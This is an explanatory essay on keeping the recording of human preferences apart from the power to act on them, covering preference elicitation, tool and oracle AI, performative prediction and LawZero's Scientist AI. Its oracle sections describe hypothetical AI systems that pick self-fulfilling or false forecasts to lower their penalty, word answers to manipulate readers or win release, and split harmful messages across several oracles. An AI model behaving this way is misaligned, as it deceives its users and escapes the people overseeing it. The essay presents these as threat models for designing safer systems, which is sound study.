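# Separating the recording of human preferences from the power to act on them

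## What it means to record a preference and to act on it

Some designs for safe artificial intelligence aim to find out what people want and record it in a usable form, without giving any system the job of bringing it about. This record of preferences may consist of survey answers, a mathematical function, a written set of principles or a computer model of a person. Researchers disagree about whether such a record can be kept separate from the power to act on it, partly because they draw the line between the two in different places.

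Bowling Green is the seat of Warren County, Kentucky, which may have as many as 200,000 residents by 2050. To learn what people wanted from that growth, Google's Jigsaw unit and a firm named InnoEngine set up What Could BG Be?, an online consultation in which residents posted short statements and voted on one another's. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports about 4,000 distinct ideas. According to *We Asked. You answered*, the published summary of the results, 7,890 residents responded 1,034,868 times over 33 days. In Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, the county's elected head, Doug Gorman, said that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping and reusing the riverfront was positive.

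So far the town had only made a record. Part of that work is elicitation, which means getting people to reveal what they want through questions, comparisons, discussion or observation of what they do. According to Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026), staff later worked with InnoEngine to sort the million data points into the categories of a comprehensive plan, which produced a Community Preferences Analysis that planners can consult.

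After the responses are recorded and read, somebody still has to choose what to build. More than four in five responses may favour redeveloping the riverfront, but that could mean a park, a row of flats or a concert stage. Carrying out the choice then takes rezoning, money, contracts and construction work. Different people can do each of these things, years apart, and the process can stop at any stage, so a county can make a very good record of preferences and read it carefully without building anything.

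### From wants to numbers

Philosophers use the word "preference" more narrowly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to a person or group, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas "good" rates a thing on its own. By that standard, a vote for redeveloping the riverfront is not quite a preference, because it shows that a resident approves of the project but not whether they would choose it over a rail service if there were money for only one.

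A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person wants more. Suppose a resident prefers a riverfront park to flats, and flats to a car park. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 50, 2 and 1, because only the order matters at this stage. Such a function exists only if her preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that, for any two options, she either prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitive means that if she likes the park at least as much as the flats, and the flats at least as much as the car park, she also likes the park at least as much as the car park.

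The gaps between the numbers mean something only with more information. The standard method of getting it, which Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined, uses gambles. If she is indifferent between getting the flats for certain and a coin toss between the park and the car park, the number for the flats belongs exactly halfway between the other two.

Few people could answer a long list of such questions. Showing someone two options and asking which is better is much easier, and Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, observes that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. The usual way to turn such verdicts into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and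 to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each option gets a score, r, and the probability that a person prefers option A to option B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the park scores 1.1 more than the flats, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1 divided by 1.33 is about 0.75, so the model predicts that the park wins about 75% of the time. A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. In practice, one starts with the verdicts and finds the scores that make them most probable. If 75 out of 100 residents picked the park over the flats, the fitted gap would be about 1.1.

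Bowling Green's 4,000 ideas make 7,998,000 possible pairs, and Bradley–Terry would describe all of them with 3,999 free numbers. With so few numbers, the model cannot represent every pattern of preferences, a limitation Fang and colleagues illustrate with rock, paper, scissors. If most people prefer the park to the flats, the flats to the stage and the stage to the park, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern. The fitting procedure still returns scores, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that these are the scores whose predictions lie closest to the real proportions, by a standard statistical measure.

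A reward model extends the method to options that nobody has compared. Developers train a neural network to compute a score from the option itself, instead of keeping one score per option. For language models, the training data are people's judgments comparing two answers to the same prompt. The output is a single number, and Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that go into it, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

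### What acting adds

These numbers do nothing by themselves. A table of scores for riverfront layouts can go unused for years. Optimizing begins when someone or something searches the options for the one that scores highest. A program that scores ten thousand layouts and prints the best one is optimizing, even though it takes no action beyond printing.

An agent chooses actions and carries them out to bring about outcomes. In the usual formal model, described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the agent takes an action and receives an observation at every step. Its policy is a rule that maps everything it has done and observed so far to probabilities for its next action. An agent redeveloping the riverfront would need a policy that covers what to do when the council votes no, when the contractor goes bankrupt and when residents object,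 while a printed layout contains no such policy.

A utility function can describe what people want, or it can serve as the goal that a machine pursues, and the mathematics looks the same in both cases. Much work on AI goes straight from the first use to the second. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) names several leading training methods that assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well, and that a system can then optimize it. The paper disputes the assumption about preferences. The proposals for separation concern the assumption about optimizing, since a developer who has the function is free not to optimize it.

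### Three places for the boundary

A design can separate learning from choosing by letting a system build the record of preferences but not letting any system search for options that score well against it. For example, a laboratory might train a reward model on people's comparisons and keep it for inspection, but never train another system to score highly on it. Leike and colleagues also separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, and they point out that this lets developers examine the goal apart from the behaviour. In their scheme, though, the reward model supplies rewards to an agent while both are still learning, so the learned preferences still shape how the agent acts.

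The separation can also come between choosing an action and carrying it out, so that the system finds the best option and then stops. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Holden Karnofsky used this example in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012 to explain tool AI, a system that works out and displays options while people take every action. Oracle AI, a system that only outputs answers to questions, is separated at the same point. Karnofsky describes the difference between a tool and an agent as one line of a program. Both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but the tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes the action.

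A stored preference is enforced only if there is an enforcing agent. This is a person, institution or machine with both the power and the task of making the record take effect. Voters in Greeley, Colorado, had such an agent when they repealed an ordinance on February 24, 2026, by 11,342 votes to 9,506. City of Greeley's *Greeley voters vote yes on 1A* (2026) reports that an 834-acre property returned to its earlier zoning as a result. Bowling Green collected far more votes, but they changed no zoning and instead inform a plan that officials still have to write.

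A design can have one of these boundaries and lack another. Suppose a council binds itself in advance to build whichever layout a program ranks first. The program only ranks and displays layouts, so choosing is formally separate from carrying out. But no one can reject the program's choice before it is carried out, because the council has already committed to enforcing it. Calling a system "advisory" therefore means little unless one knows who must follow its advice.

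### Why people want the separation, and why others doubt it

The main attraction of this separation is that mistakes can be fixed before anyone acts on them. Suppose that staff in Bowling Green had counted a thousand votes about the riverfront under the wrong heading. If the analysis were still only a document, a resident could spot the error and the staff could fix it by the afternoon. If a contractor had already demolished a building because of the error, correcting the count would not restore it.

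The worry grows with the power of whatever acts on the record. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined an AI far more intelligent than any human and set to maximize a utility function. Its makers believed the function was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked their argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, so it is best read as a measure of his alarm. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them along the way, and that a small error in the function or in the AI's model of the world would be enough to cause disaster. The harm could also last if it ended in lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world has become very unlikely to change.

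One doubt is that the boundary is too easy to cross. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, discussed a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. Tallinn replied that the harmless predictor would become part of a powerful optimizer if someone connected it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks for the best next move towards a goal and then makes it.

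Another doubt is about incentives. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools commercially, since people want things done more than they want advice on how to do them, and that agents will also learn better, since choosing which data to look at is itself a kind of action. Both doubts apply mainly to the boundary between choosing and carrying out.

Critics of the boundary between learning and choosing argue that a machine learns what people want partly by helping them. They work with assistance games, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines as two-player games in which a user and an assistant share a reward function that the assistant does not fully know at the start. Preferences can clearly be stored without being enforced, as when local governments keep reports they never act on, but people doubt whether storing them this way does any good.

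The positions differ on four questions. The first is how faithfully a record can capture what people want, which matters even to a planner who only reads the record and never builds anything. The second is whether a faithful record remains a good guide when a system optimizes for it, or whether a hard search finds options that score well but that nobody would want. This problem can arise as soon as a system starts choosing, even if it only prints its choice and stops. The third is how a record goes out of date as the people it describes grow older, move away or change their minds. The fourth is what a record achieves when those in power are free to ignore it.

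## Systems that work out the best course and only report it

Karnofsky argued for tool AI in emails to Tallinn in May and June 2011, and again in an essay in May 2012. Tool AI separates choosing an action from carrying it out. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, the essay became the most-upvoted article ever on the forum LessWrong. The essay criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected advanced AI to be an agent with a utility function and worked on the theory of making that function safe. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked a simpler option, leaving out the part of the program that acts.

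### The program line by line

During a debate with Tallinn, Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a few lines of code. The first line turns the user's request into a utility function. He imagined this step working about as well as a person who hears a request and understands what the speaker wants. A planner in Bowling Green might type that she wants a riverfront that many residents would use and that the county can afford to maintain. The resulting function is the record of preferences. It covers a single request from one person, so it is much smaller than the record the town built from a million responses.

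The program then goes through a list of possible actions. For each one, a prediction function uses the action and a fixed set of data, larger than any person could take in, to predict the outcome, and the utility function scores that outcome. If the score is higher than the best so far, the program keeps that action in place of the previous best. Suppose the list contains a park, a concert stage and a row of flats, in that order, and their predicted outcomes score 62, 71 and 40. The program first keeps the park, then replaces it with the stage, and still has the stage after scoring the flats. A new action must score strictly higher to replace the current best, so if the flats had also scored 71, the program would still have kept the stage because the stage came earlier in the list.

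The last line reports the option with the highest score. Karnofsky had in mind a report that would break the recommended action, here the stage, into its parts and show predictions for different dates and under different assumptions. The planner might notice that the stage scores well only if it hosts eighty concerts a year, add a limit on noise, and run the program again. The program uses the recorded preferences but never contacts a contractor, so carrying out the plan is still up to her.

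Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would have to do something that people and computers of the time could not. Tallinn replied that this was the function he worried about. Good predictions about the world might depend on answering very hard questions, such as whether a given program will ever stop running, and he asked what would guarantee that this work had no harmful side effects. In the phone call that began the exchange, he had raised the extreme case of a machine that turns the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer.

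Karnofsky replied that a program can compare actions only if it can estimate their consequences without performing them, and that people do this all the time. This seems right for the program he wrote down, which has fixed data and only calculates on the hardware it has, however long that takes. The reply is weaker for a system that decides what data to gather or how much computing power to obtain. Karnofsky's essay dealt with data separately. A tool that needed more data would report this and suggest how to collect them, and people would do the collecting. He allowed that the tool might also have a small set of safe, predetermined ways to fetch data, which people could widen as they gained experience.

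By the end of the emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn had identified where they disagreed. Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's view as more than 99% confidence that the first very capable AI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build an AI of another kind. Karnofsky said he would have put it more reasonably but that the summary was close enough. Tallinn put the chance of all three being true at less than 10% just because there were so many claims, and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence. Tallinn must also have doubted the individual claims, because their number alone doesn't explain such low estimates. Three independent claims at 90% each would all be true about 73% of the time, and they would need to average under about 46% for the combined chance to fall below 10%.

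They agreed that such a tool could be very dangerous in the wrong hands. Karnofsky wrote that a greedy owner would go straight to taking control of the world, perhaps by asking for superweapons. He thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning user who let others keep checks on him. Removing the line of code that acts therefore still leaves the user, who can act on much better plans than before.

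### No box and no wish

Karnofsky distinguished his idea from the question-answering systems that people at the Singularity Institute had discussed. Some of those discussions assumed a boxed AI, whose utility function conflicts with what people want, and whose keepers confine it and try to force useful answers out of it. He also described an oracle with a utility function so well designed that it "wishes" to answer helpfully. He thought that function would probably be as hard to write as one for an agent that is safe to release.

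Karnofsky's tool has no such motive to restrain or perfect. Its code contains a variable named `utility_function`, but the function describes the user's request, and the program uses it to score a list, as a route planner uses travel time. Karnofsky conceded that one could fit a utility function to the route planner's behaviour, since one can be fitted to any set of actions. But he argued that no single quantity drives the whole program, including the display, so the program has no reason to trick anyone. A tool might misread the request and rank a bad plan first, but he saw no reason to expect it to misdescribe the plan deliberately.

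Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had already argued that such systems only appear to lack goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of the essay and includes the passage from Yudkowsky that Karnofsky was answering. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn, condense what it observes, and pick one answer out of an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software also picks good answers out of enormous numbers of bad ones, and programmers routinely run it as a tool.

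The dispute depends partly on whether a program works out the best action in a distinct step. If it does, programmers can have it display that action instead of executing it. Karnofsky believed that nearly all modern software has this structure and that intelligence probably does too, though he was not highly confident of the second claim. He made an exception for a copy of a human brain enhanced by people who did not understand how it worked, which would have no obvious point at which to separate working out an action from executing it. The same difficulty arises with a neural network trained to output actions directly, which need not contain a list of scored options. People can still hold back its outputs and read them first, but they will see only recommendations, without the table of alternatives that made the original program easy to check.

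### Choosing what to tell the reader

Yudkowsky published a full reply to the essay later in 2012. He argued that a tool was less obviously the right thing to build than Karnofsky supposed, though he did not claim it was the wrong one. He also argued that the few lines of code hid most of the difficulty. By his count, the program relied on four components that nobody knew how to make: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds good plans without trying all of them, and one that explains the plan to the user.

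Karnofsky's loop tries every possible action, which no real program could do for a large problem. If a riverfront plan involves 60 yes-or-no decisions, there are about 1.15 billion billion versions of it, and a computer that scored a million of them every second would need more than 36,000 years. Route planners do not check every route either. Yudkowsky pointed to A* search, a family of methods that use a rough estimate of the remaining distance to choose which roads to explore. A faster variant, weighted A*, may miss the best route, but the route it finds is guaranteed to be within a known factor of the best. With a factor of 1.5, a driver whose best route takes 20 minutes might get one that takes 30.

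He used the Rubik's Cube to show that search can be hard even when predictions are perfect. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns will do to a cube. It still took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. For open-ended problems, then, a tool would report a good plan instead of the best one, and its choice would depend on its shortcuts as well as on the user's preferences. Two programs with the same record of what the planner wants could recommend different riverfronts because they used different shortcuts, even though nobody had thought of the shortcuts as expressing a preference.

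His reply is strongest against the fourth component, the explanation. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which nobody can read. A more capable system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might have no way of checking that the protein will fold as predicted. The natural remedy is to require plans and explanations that people can understand, which means the program has to choose among possible explanations. It must model the reader, predict what the reader would believe after each explanation, and select one by its predicted effect.

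Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example adapted from a commenter. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The system replies that there is no cure, that the patient will die soon, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The death eliminates the disease at no treatment cost and makes the prediction come true. The request, as the system represented it, did not rule out this answer.

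Changing the measure does not straightforwardly help. If the system selects explanations by how accurate the reader's beliefs turn out to be, it may favour a grim self-fulfilling prophecy. If it selects for good final outcomes, it may favour a falsehood that leads the reader to do the right thing. If it selects for how happy the reader ends up, it might persuade people to take drugs.

How far this argument applies depends on how the program writes its report. A route planner draws every route by the same fixed rule, and it does not try out different maps to see which one makes the driver turn left. For a tool like that, Karnofsky was right that neither the calculation nor the display is an instruction to maximize anything in the world. The problem arises when a plan is too complicated for a fixed display and something has to decide what to include. Language models make that decision whenever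 they write an answer. Developers who train them to score well on a reward model are selecting wording by how readers react to it, which is close to what Yudkowsky described. A system can leave every physical action to people and still optimize its text for the effect it has on them.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally works by making suggestions. Computers reallocate their own memory without asking, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overlook this software because they never see it, and that designers leave people out wherever the burden of consulting them outweighs the value of their advice. The same incentive could lead designers to let advisory tools act on their own.

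### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An oracle AI does even less than a tool, since it need not recommend anything. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that even such a narrow system poses considerable control problems. Its answers still affect the world because people respond to them.

The simplest oracle gives a probability and receives a score when the result is known. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Squared error is a standard example. The forecaster reports p, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the penalty is the square of the gap between them. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

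q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

If the true probability is 30%, reporting 30% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while reporting 10% or 50% gives 0.25. An honest report gets the lowest average penalty as long as the report doesn't change the true probability. McCarthy stated that assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes, and most later work on scoring rules has kept it.

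Performative prediction occurs when a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and economists call it reflexivity, according to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose an oracle forecasts what percentage of a town's residents will support a building plan, and the newspaper prints the forecast before the vote. Residents like to be on the winning side, so support falls to 10% if the paper prints 10% and rises to 99% if it prints 99%. To score the forecast, officials pick one resident at random and record a 1 for support or a 0 for opposition. The expected penalty is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for announcing 10% and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for announcing 99%.

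Both forecasts come true, but the penalty for 99% is about nine times smaller because a nearly unanimous town is easier to predict. The score does not depend on whether the plan is any good, and a self-fulfilling forecast of 1% would have earned the same score as 99%. If officials had scored the forecast against the measured share of supporters instead of one random resident, both forecasts would have had no error, and the choice between them would have depended on something other than the score. Under either scoring method, a system meant to find out what residents wanted has helped to decide it, so the record of their preferences partly reflects the oracle's choice of forecast.

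*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the oracle will not, in general, stick to forecasts that come true. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. Suppose a town reacts less strongly to forecasts, so that 30% support the plan and the final figure moves halfway from 30% towards whatever the newspaper prints. The only honest forecast is 30%, with an expected penalty of 0.21. But if the newspaper prints 0%, support falls to 15%, and the expected penalty is only 0.15. An oracle that minimizes its expected penalty will therefore report that nobody supports the plan, even though the town dampens the effect of every forecast and only one forecast would come true.

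The paper's example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a bank. Because depositors react to the forecast, three forecasts would be accurate if printed: 10%, 60% and 90%. Applying squared error to the paper's formula gives an average penalty of 0.09 for printing 10% or 90%, but only 0.054 for printing that a run is certain, because the alarm raises the real chance of a run to 94.6%. The forecast with the best expected score is therefore inaccurate, and it also does more than any other to cause a run.

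These cases are not unusual. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth reactions drawn at random, the chance that the best-scoring report is honest is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with the world reacting in randomly chosen ways. Across the 948 runs that finished, the average straight-line distance between the lists of reported and true probabilities was 0.10. Their simulated worlds are simple, and real readers may react less or in stranger ways, but 0.10 is a large error for a forecaster that knows exactly how its audience will respond.

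Better scoring rules are only a limited help. When there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, some rules keep the error as small as the designer wants, but they do so by penalising some mistakes exponentially more than others. A human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for the same accuracy near one-half. Such a rule would also still favour either the highest or the lowest of several self-fulfilling forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits to the model, such as subpoenaing documents to find out whether an expert had misreported, and uses them to construct a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation.

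A more promising remedy is to change how the oracle learns. The trainer treats the public's latest reaction as fixed, moves the forecast to match it, observes the new reaction, and repeats. This procedure never rewards a forecast for having moved the town. In the calmer town, a forecast of 0% produces 15% support, 15% produces 22.5%, 22.5% produces 26.25%, and the forecasts approach 30%. In the town that follows the crowd, the same procedure might settle on 10% or on 99%, depending on the first forecast. The procedure removes the push towards unanimity, but the oracle still influences what residents end up supporting.

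Fornasiere and colleagues at the safety organisation LawZero write that a predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that takes it into account may have an incentive to use it. They propose asking only conditional questions during training, namely how probable the event would be if the system output a particular number. In the town that follows the crowd, the answers would be 10% for an output of 10% and 99% for an output of 99%, and the predictor can give both without favouring either output. They add a training rule called consequence invariance, which keeps feedback about downstream effects away from the predictor, and they acknowledge that ensuring the conditional answers are accurate is still an open problem.

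### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) treats the oracle as an agent that maximizes its reward, the picture Karnofsky objected to. It also assumes that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that release brings the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle would give that answer. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, since a design that is safe under them should also be safe with weaker systems.

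Their counterfactual oracle removes the payoff from influencing readers. After the oracle produces an answer, a chance mechanism occasionally hides it from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only afterwards read what it wrote. In symbols, the reward is

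R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. An answer that talks people into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because whenever they read it, the reward is already fixed at zero. The best the oracle can do is to report what F would be if nobody ever saw the report.

If 30% of residents in the town that follows the crowd would support the plan when the newspaper prints no forecast, the counterfactual oracle reports 30%. In an erased round, that answer has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 10% and about 0.69 for an answer of 99%. The answer of 99% no longer has an advantage, because that advantage depended on residents reading the forecast.

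The 30% figure is right for a planner who wants to know what residents think without the machine's influence. But if the newspaper prints it, some supporters may decide that the plan is lost. The oracle can't predict how many, because it is designed to predict only what would happen if nobody read its predictions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its basic profit if an erasure hid the forecast, and 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the forecast if the forecast was public. The network learned only from erased rounds, and its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in public ones. For a company with a basic profit of 6, the trained network forecasts 6, but the company makes 7.8 when that forecast is public. A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 70% of 6 plus 60%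 of 10.5 is 10.5, but the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to find it.

The method also has practical drawbacks. The question must concern something that an automatic system can measure without being open to manipulation. A doctor who asks whether a treatment will work learns nothing useful unless someone tests the treatment in the erased rounds without having seen the answer. When an answer is erased, the town must also go without a forecast. If officials asked a second oracle the same question, the first might anticipate this and report what would happen once people had read the second one's answer.

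In some uses, people want the world in which a forecast is read to differ from the unread world it describes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that a warning should lead people to prevent what it predicts. If an oracle reports that a bridge will collapse by spring, and engineers read this and repair the bridge, the forecast was good even though it turned out false. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the system's planning model. Real answers can then be kept, but the forecasts depend on how well that model represents a world without them.

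### Keeping the answers short

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers. Its designers check beforehand that no answer on the list could lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the only answers are "yes" and "no". More generally, the designers might estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones. People read every answer, and the oracle receives its reward later, based on what happened. For instance, it might predict which company's shares will do best over the next week and receive a reward of 1 if that company comes first, 0 if it comes last, and something in between otherwise.

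This limits what an oracle can do with persuasive wording, but it does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If the oracle in the crowd-following town can choose only between "10%" and "99%", it will still choose 99%. Armstrong and O'Rourke test for this problem by checking whether a question is top answer preserving, meaning that the same answer scores best whether the oracle stays silent or speaks. In this town, support is 30% if the oracle stays silent, so 10% scores better than 99%. Once people can read the answer, 99% scores better, so the question fails. A question about whether the river will flood next week would pass, as long as nobody can do anything about the river.

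The oracle must also care only about its next answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over a series of harmless ones. Running several oracles side by side raises the same problem. Suppose the longest safe message is five bits, which allows 32 answers, and a question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could each supply half of the ten bits required. But if nobody can check the first half before reading the second, each could deliver half of a message that leads to their release. The method is safe only where people can verify and reward each part before moving on to the next.

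Some questions require extra work before the oracle can be rewarded for its answer. If officials ask which of several research projects would succeed and then fund only that one, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second project, picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice turns out. People can judge the difference themselves, so the officials do not have to write down a definition of success in advance.

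An oracle limited to 32 possible answers can name the best of 32 riverfront layouts, but it cannot show the planner why that layout is best or what would happen if attendance fell short. Karnofsky counted on people using that kind of information to catch a bad plan before they built it.

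## Systems trained to know what people want without wanting anything

The counterfactual and low-bandwidth designs start with an oracle that wants a reward and restrict what it could gain by misleading people. LawZero, whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to train a system that wants nothing. Its design, called the Scientist AI, would predict what happens in the world, including what people say and choose, without preferring any outcome. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that building honesty into AI would also make it safe, which reduces the safety problem to training a system to be honest.

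The design separates learning from choosing. A trained network estimates probabilities, and any choice based on them is made outside the network, either by code that people can read or by the person who asked.

### What makes a system an agent

Fornasiere and colleagues break agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes and favour behaviour that leads to them. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. A system is an agent to the extent that it has all three, so removing any one of them should make it much less dangerous. For example, an intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect the world if it has no affordances, and a system without goals has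 no reason to push the world in any direction, even if it has every affordance.

The Scientist AI is meant to have high intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. Deleting the line of code that carries out actions, as Karnofsky proposed, removes affordances. Goal-directedness is harder to remove because training can produce goals that nobody specified.

Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which sorts cases into classes, is not goal-directed if its training only rewards it for matching what happened. But by this standard it has a small preference if its developers count errors on one class double, for example by training a spam filter to treat blocking a real email as twice as bad as letting an advert through.

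A language model that has only learned the patterns of human text has no goals as a predictor. It may still generate goal-directed text, because the people whose writing it learned from were pursuing goals. Further training on human feedback can give it goals more directly.

### Recording a want as something somebody said

LawZero's remedy for goals that a model picks up from text is contextualization, which rewrites the training data so that every claim has a source. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of record. A factual observation is a measured value, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something, and where and when. Most ordinary text falls into the second category.

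Suppose a resident of Bowling Green writes, "The riverfront should be a park." An ordinary language model would learn from this to produce similar sentences. The Scientist AI's data would instead record that a resident posted those words on the consultation website on a certain date, which is true whether or not a park is a good idea. The predictor can treat the resident's want as evidence about the resident and has no reason to adopt it. Bengio and colleagues give the example "Red is the best color", which is phrased as a fact but expresses a preference, so the data records it as something Bengio said.

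A predictor that only attributed statements to their sources would just imitate those sources, even if it cited them accurately. It must also assign probabilities to statements that nobody has observed, such as "most residents would visit a riverfront park every month", and these probabilities have to fit the recorded posts and votes. When a source makes a claim, the predictor must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why the source made it. Users can then ask whether the claim is true instead of asking what somebody would say about it.

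Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would start to repeat them, while a model trained on attributed text would mainly learn more about the people who make them. The same should apply to statements about what people want. If a property developer's employees filled a consultation with ten thousand posts in favour of building flats, the predictor could attribute them to a campaign, provided the data showed who had posted them.

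The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting with broad assumptions and updating them on all the data by the rules of probability. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and what a resident really wants is presumably unobservable too. With enough data and computing power, the predictor should be able to determine whether the posterior for "most residents would accept flats if rents were capped" lies between, say, 60% and 70%. That result would reflect the evidence, but the residents might still want something else. The predictor is also not guaranteed to converge on the truth about moral questions, if there is one.

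Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must do but do not yet provide a finished algorithm. They assume that plain facts will dominate the predictor's explanations, because a single fact can explain what many different people say. This is plausible for astronomy, where the Earth's orbit explains a vast number of textbook sentences, but less plausible for what people want. Bowling Green's million responses may reflect no single fact about what residents want, only the different and partly unformed views of 7,890 people.

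### Keeping consequences out of training

Even with attributed data, training could create a goal by rewarding the predictor for its effects. LawZero's rule of consequence invariance forbids this. Developers may not choose among saved versions of the predictor based on which made users happiest, or even which made forecasts that came closest to what happened after people read them. They may add those later events to the data for a new training run, as ordinary observations. The predictor can then learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, but its training does not reward it for causing them.

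The formal version of the rule covers every relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats any predictor and its relabelled version identically. A training process that favoured one future over an equally likely alternative would fail this test.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up is whatever the predictor announces, as long as the announcement is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so the predictor could steer the number by choosing among them. To hold the number near 5, the predictor would announce 75% whenever the number was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

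A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because its forecasts must stay the same when up and down are swapped. If it gives 75% at −3, it must give 25% at +3 and 50% at zero. It can still steer the number towards zero, since pulling inwards from both sides is symmetric. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave open how much protection the rule gives where the world has few such symmetries. A future with a riverfront park and a future with flats are not mirror images, so it is unclear how far the rule would stop a predictor from favouring one of them.

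### Separating ideas from judgments

The Scientist AI has two learned parts. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator gives them probabilities. Suppose a planner asks whether a riverfront park would be busy in winter. The generator might suggest that the answer depends on whether the paths are lit. If the estimator gives a 30% chance that they will be, an 80% chance of a busy park with lights and a 40% chance without them, the answer is

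0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

Only the estimator has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a powerful but untrusted prover offers arguments to a limited but trustworthy verifier. A misleading argument does little harm if the estimator correctly gives it a low probability. An omission is harder to catch. If the generator never mentions lighting, the estimator has no argument to reject, although its direct estimate of the answer provides a partial check.

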